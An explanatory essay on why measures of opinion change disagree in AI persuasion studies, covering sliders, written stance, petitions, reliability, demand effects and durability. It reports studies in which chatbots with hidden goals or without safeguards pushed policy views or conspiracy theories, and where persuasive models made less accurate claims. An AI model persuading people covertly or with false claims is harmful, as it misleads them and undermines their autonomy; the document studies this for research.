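# Why measures of opinion change disagree in studies of AI influence

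## How AI influence studies measure opinion change, and what it means for measures to disagree

AI influence studies are experiments that test whether talking with an AI system, or reading AI-written text, changes what people think or do. Most use a chatbot built on a large language model, and most concern politics, though researchers have also studied investments, health products and conspiracy theories. Universities, the UK government's AI Security Institute and developers such as Google DeepMind, which published such results for its Gemini 3 Pro model, run these experiments. Researchers measure influence through the attitudes people report, the texts they write, the ratings they give the AI and the actions they take. These measures often support different conclusions about the same conversation.

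An imaginary participant, Ruth, spends ten minutes discussing a road-pricing scheme with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. Her support, measured on a slider from 0 to 100, rises from 45 before the conversation to 55 afterwards. The researchers ask her to write a short post for a local forum, and hers repeats two of the chatbot's points and favours the scheme on balance. She rates the chatbot four out of five for helpfulness but answers "not really" when the survey asks whether it changed her mind. When a petition for the scheme then appears, she closes it. Ruth's opinion changed according to the slider and the post, but not according to her own account or her response to the petition.

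### The four kinds of measure

The slider records an attitude, which is how favourably a person regards something. Surveys often use the same format to record beliefs, which are how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true. One can change without the other, since Ruth might become quite sure that road pricing cuts traffic without liking the scheme any better. Researchers use the two terms loosely. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind study, uses "belief" for a 0–100 rating of support for a policy, which is an attitude in the sense used here.

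Ruth's post has a written stance, which is the side a coder judges the text to argue for, whatever its author privately thinks. A coder is a person or program that labels texts under fixed instructions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), outside raters judged which position each paragraph took. The researchers then measured how far 7,996 readers moved towards that position on a 0–100 scale. The same experiment therefore used written stance to describe the message and attitude to describe its effect.

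Her "not really" is a report of perceived influence, a person's own judgement of whether the AI changed their mind. Her four out of five for helpfulness is a rating of the chatbot, which may be unrelated to its influence on her. Akbulut and colleagues collected similar ratings on five-point scales, asking participants whether the chatbot was knowledgeable, balanced, repetitive or enjoyable.

The petition is a behavioural measure, meaning that it records an action that requires participants to give something or has some consequence. They usually give only a name and an email address, or part of a bonus of a few pounds.

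### The standard experiment

A researcher can learn little from Ruth's ten-point increase alone. She might have given a higher answer because she thought harder about the question the second time she saw it. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers randomly assign people to the treatment or a comparison group and compare the groups' averages.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual experimental design. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterward, participants rated the stance again. The treatment effect is the average difference in final ratings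 between people who talked to a persuader and people who had the neutral chat, adjusted for their initial ratings. Members of the public acting as persuaders produced an effect of 4.7 points, and AI's effect was 8.2 points larger. Each version of the treatment, such as one model with one persuasion prompt, is called a condition.

The choice of comparison group changes what a measured effect means. If the comparison group has a neutral chat, both groups spend a quarter of an hour typing to a machine, so that experience can't explain a difference between them. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their comparison group cards with one-sided arguments. A result of zero in that design would mean that the chatbot persuaded people as much as the cards did, which could still be a good deal. Two studies can therefore disagree about "the effect of AI" even if they use the same sliders and chatbots.

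Researchers can also measure attitudes beforehand more easily than actions. Ruth can answer the slider twice, and her first answer lets researchers remove much of the stable difference between her and other people from the analysis. She can hardly sign the same petition before and after. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but without a first measurement, estimates for actions tend to be noisier, and researchers can't tell from a single signature whether Ruth would have signed anyway.

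### Units

Effects come in three main units. The simplest is the percentage point, which measures the difference between two shares. In the policy part of the Google DeepMind study, 462 of 1,192 people (38.8%) who talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal, but no instruction to manipulate, agreed to sign a petition supporting the chatbot's side. Of those who read the cards, 409 of 1,218 (33.6%) agreed, so the effect is 5.2 percentage points. Many researchers, including Hackenburg and colleagues, also use "percentage points" for movement on a 0–100 slider, which is a different quantity. An average shift of ten points on a slider may mean that everyone moved ten points or that a tenth of the participants moved from one end to the other.

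An odds ratio is calculated from the same counts. The odds of signing are the number of signers divided by the number of non-signers, which gives 462/730 = 0.633 with the chatbot and 409/809 = 0.506 with the cards. The ratio of the two is 1.25. The share of signers rose from 33.6% to 38.8%, so people were about 15% more likely to sign, not 25%. When an outcome becomes more common, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the shares.

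The donation results from the same participants show that whether the chatbot appears to have influenced signing more than giving depends on the unit. With the chatbot, 174 of 1,192 people agreed to give part of their bonus to what they believed was a civic non-profit, compared with 147 of 1,218 with the cards. That difference of 2.5 percentage points is half the effect on the petition, but the odds ratio is the same for both, at 1.25.

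For scales that have no natural unit, researchers use the standardised effect, d, which is the treatment effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some participants hold one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. The conversation moved them by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The standard deviation was about 1.36 points, so d = 0.49/1.36 = 0.36. The researchers also turned one of their three questions into a mock vote, counting support as a vote in favour and every other answer as a vote against. By this measure, the conversation shifted 21% of the vote.

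Their other treatment, eight weeks with an assistant that slipped in arguments on the subject when it could, had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point in the mock vote. The effect of the open conversation was about ten times as large in standard deviations and about twenty times as large in percentage points, although the 1-point estimate is too imprecise to put much weight on the second ratio. The ratios differ because the mock vote changes only when people cross the line between neutral and support. Ruth's move from 45 to 55 would change her vote, but a larger move from 10 to 40 would not.

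Converting results to a common scale doesn't make them fully comparable. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 roughly converts it to standard deviations, so an odds ratio of 1.25 becomes 0.12. But this assumes that each yes or no reflects an underlying willingness to act that varies continuously and has a bell-shaped distribution. Even two effects already reported in standard deviations (d) may not be comparable, because some researchers divide by the spread of answers before the conversation and others by the spread afterwards.

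### Three senses of "disagree"

Measures can disagree about size. In one study in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. The first effect may be larger, as most readers will feel, but comparing the two requires converting them to a common scale, which makes this the weakest of the three senses of disagreement. Judging the sizes without that conversion is a mistake, and comparing statistical significance is a cruder version of it. In the Google DeepMind data, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.06 to 1.48 for the petition and 0.98 to 1.58 for the donation. Only the petition interval excludes 1, the value for no effect. It would still be wrong to report that the chatbot affected petitions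 but not donations, because the two estimates are the same and the donation estimate is only less precise.

Measures can also disagree about how conditions rank. Suppose that a prompt full of facts raises support by 12 points on a slider and petition signing by 5 percentage points, while an emotional prompt raises support by 6 points and signing by 9. Both prompts raise both measures, but the factual prompt has the larger effect on support and the emotional prompt has the larger effect on signing. Agreement on ranking is usually summarized by the condition-level correlation, which shows whether conditions with larger effects on one measure also have larger effects on another. Anyone who uses an attitude scale to decide which of two models is more dangerous relies on this correlation being high, regardless of how large the effects are on each measure.

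Finally, the measures may show change in different people. In this invented example, four people answer a slider question and write a post, both before and after a conversation. A coder scores each post from 0 to 100 for how much it favours the policy.

| Participant | Slider before | Slider after | Change | Post before | Post after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | +20 | 40 | 43 | +3 |
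| B | 44 | 60 | +16 | 35 | 46 | +11 |
| C | 61 | 65 | +4 | 58 | 59 | +1 |
| D | 53 | 53 | 0 | 47 | 56 | +9 |
| Average | 47 | 57 | +10 | 45 | 51 | +6 |

Both measures rise on average, but the correlation between the two columns of changes is exactly zero. A moved furthest on the slider and hardly at all in writing, while D didn't move the slider but wrote a clearly warmer post. A paper that printed only the averages in the bottom row would seem to show that the two measures agree.

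Medical statisticians have studied for decades whether an early sign that predicts how patients will fare can also show how well a treatment works, because they would like to judge a drug without waiting years for survival data. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from breast cancer. Patients whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery had less than half the hazard of relapse or death of other patients (a ratio of 0.44). Across 12 randomised trials, however, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later outcomes. One reason is that healthier patients do well on both measures whatever drug they get. The same can easily happen with opinions. Politically engaged people may both like a petition more and sign more petitions, which would produce a strong association between liking and signing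 even if a prompt that raised liking did not raise signing.

The change in Ruth's slider does not measure the chatbot's effect on her, because nobody can observe what she would have answered after a neutral chat. Researchers can instead compare treatment effects between groups of people. Hackenburg and colleagues did this and found attitude effects mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, and signing effects mostly among people who did.

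### How random error produces disagreement

Measures would disagree somewhat even if they all recorded the same thing. Ruth might set the slider at 45 one day and 51 another without changing her view. Classical test theory, the standard account in psychology, treats any observed score as a true score plus random error, which *Estimating true standard deviations* (Trafimow, 2014) writes as X = T + E. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true scores. It ranges from 0, for pure noise, to 1.

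Random error does not shift an average in either direction, but it does spread the answers out. Since d has that spread in its denominator, d shrinks:

observed d = true d × √reliability

Suppose the true effect is 0.50 on both attitudes and written stance. An attitude scale with a reliability of 0.81 will show an effect of 0.50 × √0.81 = 0.45. If a single coder scores the posts with a reliability of 0.36, they will show an effect of 0.50 × √0.36 = 0.30. The effect on attitudes now looks 50% larger than the effect on writing, entirely because the two measures differ in reliability. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, reverses the formula to recover the true value. For example, an observed d of 0.40 with a reliability of 0.25 implies a true effect of 0.40/√0.25 = 0.80.

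This shrinkage does not affect the raw difference in slider points, which is a good reason to report that difference next to d. With yes-or-no labels, however, random errors shrink even the raw difference. If a coder mislabels a random 10% of favourable posts and a random 10% of unfavourable ones, a true difference of 20 percentage points in the share of favourable posts is measured as 16.

Asking more questions makes a measure more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which Ellis also uses, k similar questions that each have reliability ρ have a joint reliability of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Three questions with a reliability of 0.50 each have a joint reliability of 0.75. This matters when a study changes the number of questions partway through. Velez and colleagues asked one question about basic income in their weekly surveys and three at the end, so the weekly effects, measured in standard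 deviations, would be somewhat smaller than the final one even if the underlying effect had stayed the same.

Correlations suffer from the error in both measures at once:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.45, the square root of the reliabilities' product is √0.36 = 0.60, and the observed correlation is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. The square root is also a ceiling on the average observed correlation, because even two measures of exactly the same thing would correlate at 0.60 on average with these reliabilities. The correlation in any one study may be higher or lower, because measurement error also makes the estimates more variable (*We need to talk about reliability*).

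Changes are noisier than the answers they come from. Subtracting one of Ruth's answers from the other cancels most of what is stable about her but keeps the errors in both answers. If each answer has a reliability of 0.85 and the two correlate at 0.75, the change between them has a reliability of only (0.85 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.40. With ordinary survey questions, we should therefore expect individual changes on two measures to correlate weakly, even when the underlying changes are quite closely related.

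### Correlations from a handful of conditions

It is hard to tell whether two measures rank conditions differently when a study has few conditions, even if it has many participants. The first petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues had 8,000 participants but only 15 conditions, so its correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing (r = 0.05) is based on 15 data points. The second study had eight conditions and a correlation of r = 0.18.

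The usual confidence interval for a correlation uses a transformation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, which *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* sets out. It has three steps:

1. Convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For r = 0.05, z is also 0.05.
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of conditions. With 15 conditions this is 1.96/√12 = 0.57, so z runs from −0.52 to 0.62.
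3. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1). The interval for r runs from −0.47 to 0.55.

For the eight conditions of the second study, the same steps give a range of −0.60 to 0.79 for the correlation. Both studies' results are consistent with no relationship between attitude effects and signing effects, but also with a fairly strong one in either direction, so neither is evidence that the two are unrelated. A study would need about 97 conditions to estimate a correlation near zero to within 0.2 in either direction.

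Even these intervals may be the wrong width. The formula assumes that the points are independent, as *Confidence intervals for validation statistics with data truncation in genomic prediction* states. But the 15 conditions came from pairing each of five AI models with three kinds of conversation, and conditions that share a model or a prompt are unlikely to be fully independent.

The attenuation formula applies here too, but it uses the reliability of the estimated effects. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) defines this as the share of the variation in estimated effects across experiments that reflects true differences rather than sampling error, which comes from chance differences between the groups. Suppose the estimated effects of several prompts on signing have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5. The reliability is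 then 1 − 1.5²/2² = 0.44. More participants would raise it, as would prompts whose effects differ more. If all the prompts work about equally well, no realistic number of participants will rank them reliably. In the 262 online experiments that Provenzano studied, run at a scale of millions of customers, the reliability of the effects on the main business outcome was about 0.10.

Error shared by two measures can instead raise the correlation between their effects. If chance sends unusually agreeable people to one prompt, they will move the slider further and sign more often, so the prompt will look strong on both measures. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a study from Netflix, shows that this shared error adds to the observed association between effects, and that running more experiments of the same size does not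 remove it. Provenzano avoids it by randomly splitting the people in each experiment and taking one measure from each half. When the same people supply both outcomes, a high condition-level correlation may be partly an artefact. A correlation near zero is more plausibly explained by noisy effects and too few conditions than by shared error, which would normally have raised it.

### Reliability and validity

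None of these corrections addresses validity, which is whether a measure records what researchers think it records. Suppose Ruth guesses that the researchers hope to see her opinion change, and she moves the slider ten points to please them. Psychologists call this a demand effect. If everyone in the persuasion condition does the same, the slider will be highly reliable, but it will measure their willingness to please the researchers. A larger sample would estimate the demand effect more precisely without removing it.

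Whether a measure is valid depends on what it is used for. Ruth's answer, "Not really," is good evidence of what she believes about her own mind but doubtful evidence of how the chatbot affected it. Her post shows which side she argued, but she may have picked that side because it was easier to write. She may have closed the petition because she does not give her email address to strangers, in which case her refusal is little evidence of her opinion on road pricing.

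Disagreement between two measures can therefore mean that both measure the same thing with a lot of noise, or that they measure different things. The usual test is to divide the observed correlation by its ceiling. In the example above, 0.36/0.60 gives 0.60, well short of 1, which would suggest two related but distinct things. The test depends on accurate reliability estimates, and Ellis warns that coefficient alpha, which most papers report, is generally a lower bound on reliability, so the corrected correlation can be too high. Correction also widens the interval around the correlation. If the ceiling for the 15 petition conditions were also 0.60, the interval of −0.47 to 0.55 would become −0.79 to 0.91, which covers most of the possible range from −1 to 1.

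## Self-reported attitudes

A slider records where a person put a marker between two labelled ends, at one moment, in response to one wording of a question. The number has no natural unit, so one person's move from 45 to 55 may not be the same change of opinion as another's move from 85 to 95. The midpoint is also ambiguous, because an answer of 50 on road pricing can mean that the person doesn't care or that they see strong reasons on both sides.

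Researchers use identical sliders to measure attitudes, beliefs, certainty and intentions, so the wording of the question determines which of these the marker represents. Certainty is how sure Ruth is of her answer, since she could rate her support at 55 and hold that view firmly or loosely. An intention is what she expects to do, such as how likely she would be to share a post about the scheme.

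Single questions often mix attitude, belief and certainty. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people how confident they were that a conspiracy theory was true, from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). This scale combines belief with certainty, and a 50 could come from someone who had weighed the evidence or from someone who knew none. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, measured attitudes with three questions, which asked how far participants supported a policy, whether it would be a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The last question is close to a question about belief, and a chatbot that presents many facts might well change answers to it more than answers to the first.

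### Stored attitudes and assembled answers

Survey researchers disagree about where people's answers come from. On the conventional account, Ruth has a stored attitude to road pricing and reports it with some random error, so her answer (X) is her true attitude (T) plus error (E), or X = T + E. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes surveys that asked the same Americans the same question twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. By most estimates, error makes up half or more of the variance in a typical attitude question, and Zaller and Feldman object that "error" is then little more than a label for unexplained variance.

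Answers also shift systematically with the questionnaire, which random error can't explain. In a Cold War experiment, 73% of people who had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia said they would let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 37% of those who hadn't.

Zaller and Feldman propose instead that people assemble most answers on the spot. Their basic unit is the consideration, which is any reason for favouring one side of an issue, and they make three assumptions:

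1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
2. They answer by averaging the considerations that are in mind at that moment.
3. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but recent thoughts have an advantage.

One of their respondents, a teacher, wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Remarks that people made just after answering a question correlated with their answers at about 0.70. The theory predicts such a correlation, but some people may have been justifying the answers they had just given. The theory probably doesn't fit every opinion. Zaller later acknowledged that the fuller version leaves out some less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape.

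The two accounts explain a ten-point shift differently. Suppose Ruth holds nine considerations in favour of road pricing, each scored 100, and eleven against, each scored 0, and all are equally likely to come to mind. Her answers will average 45. A chatbot could raise the average to about 55 by teaching her four or five new points in favour. It could also do so without teaching her anything, by making the nine she already had one and a half times as likely to come to mind (13.5/24.5 = 0.55). The slider would show the same result in both cases, but the second kind of shift should fade as she forgets the conversation.

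If the stored-attitude account is right, random error cancels out in a large group, so an average shift of ten points means that attitudes moved, unless something biased the reports. There is also less reason to expect the shift to fade. Fading would not show which account is right, however, because people also forget arguments and hear replies to them. An assembled answer is not a false one, because if Ruth voted that afternoon, she would probably vote with the same considerations in mind.

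### Information density

The largest set of slider results comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who ran three experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They count 76,977 participants, but this includes repeat participation by some of the 42,357 individuals. Each participant discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, which argued for the position using a strategy chosen at random from eight, such as storytelling, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Most people in the control group chatted about topics such as pets or office work.

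The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved attitudes by 11.8 points on the 0–100 scale. Several factors changed the size of the effect:

| Comparison | Difference in effect (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Open models with a second model picking the most persuasive reply | +2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence against "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 |
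| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model made in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and the correlation was 0.77 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Over all the conditions, density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in effects. Accuracy was often lower where persuasion was higher. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A rise on the slider therefore doesn't show that people learned something true.

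It is less clear that density itself persuades people. The researchers randomised the strategies, which differ in more than the number of claims they produce. Letting a second model pick the open models' replies added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that predicts a gain of 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. Either most of the improvement came from something else, or the claims got better as well as more numerous.

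The density result also fits both accounts of the survey response. Twenty favourable claims in nine minutes give a person new reasons and also bring those reasons to mind just before the slider appears.

### How and when researchers ask

If answers before and after the conversation correlate at 0.75, adjusting for the first answer removes 56% of the variance in the second (0.75²), which improves precision as much as multiplying the sample size by 2.3. But asking the question before the conversation may change the second answer. People may stick to what they said, which would shrink the measured effect, or they may work out from the repetition what the study is about.

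In 2021 the political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared the designs and concluded that researchers could largely dismiss these concerns. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this conclusion rests on six experiments with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. Most AI persuasion studies recruit similar people, so the conclusion applies better to their participants than to the general public. Many of these studies, however, do more than have participants rate their opinion on the same slider before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues also had participants write out the reasons for their view before the chatbot began, so the effects were measured in people who had just put their position into words.

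The measured change in opinion can depend heavily on when in a session people are asked. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 1,092 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Those whom the model had misled then had a second conversation that corrected its false claims, and their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 below where it had started. It is reasonable for people to change their minds when they learn that they were lied to, but Zaller and Feldman's theory also predicts swings this large within one sitting, because it holds that people's answers follow the arguments they heard most recently.

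Scales with several questions reduce random error, as the Spearman–Brown formula shows, but they don't remove error that the questions share. A respondent who answers three questions in a row has the same considerations in mind for each, so the answers will be consistent and look reliable, even if all three would be different next month.

When a study measures opinion with a single question, the result may depend on which question the researchers chose. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a debunking chatbot within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, it reduced belief in people's own conspiracy theories and belief in a cover-up by 7.0 points each. Trust in the official explanation rose by only 2.4 points, with an interval that included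 zero, perhaps because officials had explained so little.

### Demand effects

A participant who rates their support for road pricing, talks for nine minutes with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rates their support again can guess what the study is about. They may raise their rating partly out of politeness. A control group that chats about a neutral topic such as pets doesn't solve this, because its members get no hint of which way their ratings should move.

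*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) provides the main evidence against the objection that participants report the attitudes they think researchers want. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. The treatment effects stayed the same. Even participants who were paid to give the expected answers did not reliably do so.

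*Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (Sood, 2019) offers a less comforting explanation, that few participants took the information in. Telling people the hypothesis mostly raised the share who could identify it by 0 to 10 percentage points in one of the samples, and by 25 at most. If an extra 10% of participants know the hypothesis and each moves ten points to please the researchers, the average moves by one point, which an experiment can easily miss. This is good evidence that demand effects are small in surveys where people barely notice the purpose. A persuasive chatbot's side is much harder to miss, but knowing it is not the same as knowing what the researchers hope to find, and some participants may suspect a test of gullibility and resist.

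Comparisons between conditions within the persuasion experiments are more useful. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the smallest model moved attitudes by 1.2 points and GPT-4o by 8.4, with the same questions and similar instructions. People who were merely being polite should have been about as polite to both, unless the small model argued so badly that they couldn't tell which view it was arguing for. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect was 64% of the usual size, even in conversations where it did argue for the conspiracy theory. Demand could still add a similar amount to every condition, but it doesn't easily explain such differences between them.

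Costello and colleagues also found that chatbots promoting conspiracy theories raised belief but barely increased participants' willingness to post in favour of the theories. They argue that demand would have moved both. This works only if the pressure was equal on the two measures, which they assert without testing and which there is good reason to doubt. Moving a slider takes a second, but writing a post in support of a conspiracy theory means composing something embarrassing for researchers to read, so an agreeable person might do the first but not the second. When the chatbot argued against the theory, belief and posting both moved, as they also would if people were being agreeable and had nothing to be embarrassed about. The argument therefore rules out only a crude form of demand, in which people push every answer equally far towards the chatbot's side.

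The rise in belief is better evidence by itself, because few participants would guess that university researchers hoped to see more belief in conspiracy theories, particularly after a consent form warned them that the information might be inaccurate.

Researchers can test directly for demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. They usually tell one group that they hope for high answers and another that they hope for low ones, and the gap between the groups shows how far deliberate pressure can move the result. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of experimental economics, concludes that good design is normally enough and that bounding methods like this one work well where doubts remain. Costello and colleagues cite earlier, reassuring studies instead of measuring demand effects in their own. Adding the two groups to a chatbot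 experiment would be an easy improvement, provided the researchers also checked that participants had noticed the message.

### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants for their opinions again after a month. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36% of its original size. In a second set of conversations on a wider range of issues, 42% of the effect remained. A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the remaining effect, since few people would remember a month later which answer they thought the researchers wanted.

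Some participants in the same follow-up had read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved their attitudes by 6.1 points at first, and the effect after a month was 3.0 points. The conversation's advantage over the message fell from 2.9 points to about 0.1 over that month. The interval for this decline is wide, from 0.5 to 5.2 points, so some of the advantage may have survived. With the same slider and questions, a researcher who measured attitudes only at the end of the session would find conversation clearly more persuasive than text, while one who measured them only a month later would find almost no difference. This looks more like arguments fading from memory than a lasting change in a stored attitude.

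The 2026 study of unfolding events provides only weak evidence of longer-lasting change, although work on conspiracy theories is often cited for it. Besides the Trump experiment, with 472 believers, Costello and colleagues ran one with 1,042 believers about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The immediate reduction was again about 7 points. In both follow-ups, participants answered questions about later events rather than the original theory, so the results measure whether scepticism spread but can't show how much of the first change remained.

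Two months after the Trump experiment, there was a second attempt on Trump's life, and the researchers surveyed participants again. Among the 270 believers who returned, those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the new attempt (odds ratio 0.52). The Kirk follow-up was larger (872 people) and had a preregistered analysis. About a month after the experiment, the chatbot had made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but after the researchers adjusted for who had come back, the difference was 2.3 points and no longer statistically significant.

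The researchers also estimated that 12% of each person's initial change carried over to beliefs about the church shooting. They call this estimate suggestive, and it comes from comparing people whose beliefs moved by different amounts, which were not randomised. The larger, preregistered comparison of the randomised groups deserves more weight, and it points to little spillover.

### Whether scale change is too thin an outcome

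Communication researchers Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that measuring persuasion by short-term movement on a scale reduces it to a reaction to a stimulus. They want studies of persuasion to include changes in behaviour, in where people look for information and in long-term beliefs. They also argue that people respond to what they think the chatbot is. In transcripts from an earlier debunking experiment, some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A before-and-after slider shows that this person's opinion didn't change, but not why.

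Wardle and colleagues accept that randomised experiments are essential for establishing cause, and randomisation answers part of their own criticism. People who think chatbots are naive end up in the treatment and control groups in equal proportions, so they can't create a false average effect. Transcripts can't show what someone would have believed without the conversation. The criticism is stronger against claims about why persuasion works. If a fact-filled chatbot persuades partly because people take it for an expert, counting its claims will overstate how much the facts persuaded them.

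Researchers can address the complaint that studies cover too short a period with the same tools, by asking again after a month or, as Velez and colleagues did, by running the treatment for eight weeks. The artificial setting is harder to fix. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues stayed for seven turns on average, though they could have stopped after two and still received their fee, which suggests real interest. But they had already agreed to take a paid survey, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would choose to have a long, dense political argument with an AI.

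## The arguments people write

Ruth's forum post gives reasons as well as a position, and other people can read it. Someone running an influence campaign might care more about posts like hers than about slider answers. But posts are harder to measure, because a coder has to judge each one's written stance, meaning the side it argues for.

### Turning a text into a score

Some researchers score each sentence of a text and average the scores. Suppose Ruth writes a five-sentence post about road pricing, and each sentence gets +1 if it favours the policy, −1 if it opposes it and 0 otherwise. If her sentences score +1, +1, 0, −1 and −1, the post averages 0. But if her last sentence is "So I'd vote against it", a coder who read the post as a whole would call it opposed. The results differ because averaging gives a passing remark as much weight as a conclusion. Averaging does limit the effect of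 a coder's mistakes, since misreading one sentence affects only a fifth of the score, rather than all of it as misreading the whole post would.

Results also depend on whether coders are asked to judge what a text argues or guess what its author believes. Researchers who study social media usually ask for the guess. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared coders' guesses from the tweets of 1,129 Americans with the same people's survey answers about Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines. Excluding people whose survey answers were neutral, more than 90% of the tweets coded as pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown matched their authors' answers. But coders almost never confidently identified the neutral people. Complaints could also mislead coders, since many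 parents who tweeted that home-schooling had exhausted them still supported lockdowns.

Persuasion studies often recruit people without firm views. An undecided person's post can easily look like an advocate's, because the writer has to say something. An AI writing assistant makes it even harder to infer the writer's opinion from the post, because some of the words and ideas then come from the model.

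### An assistant that takes sides

Much of the research on AI assistance and written stance builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply, in at least five sentences, to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. About a second and a half after they stopped typing, the assistant suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. For half of the assisted writers, the model had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad.

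Five hundred outside judges then labelled the sentences. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Participants who wrote with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and those who wrote with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, not to 57%. The average scores support this reading. On a scale from −1 to 1, each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29. A true doubling of the favourable sentences would have produced nearly all of that change, so the share of critical sentences could hardly have fallen. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.58, so a shift of 0.29 is d = 0.5.

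In a survey after the task, participants answered the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers did not put this question first, to make its connection with the task less obvious. Of those who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said yes, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers the other way (d = 0.19). The effect on what people wrote was more than twice as large as the effect on their survey answers.

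One possible reason is convenience, since people paid by the task may accept the model's suggestions to finish sooner. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and about 25% together with the model, and accepted only 11.5% whole. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggested text.

The model's own words could still account for much of the difference. Judges found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side, as did 62% of its completions of sentences that participants had begun. If the accepted suggestions were as one-sided as those offered, and the people who accepted them would otherwise have written like the control group, sentences containing the model's words would contribute 0.20 to 0.25 of the 0.29 difference, depending on which way the remaining suggestions leaned. The true contribution is probably smaller,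 because people who already agreed with the model accepted more of its text. Accepting a sentence also isn't always careless, since someone may do so because it expresses their own view well.

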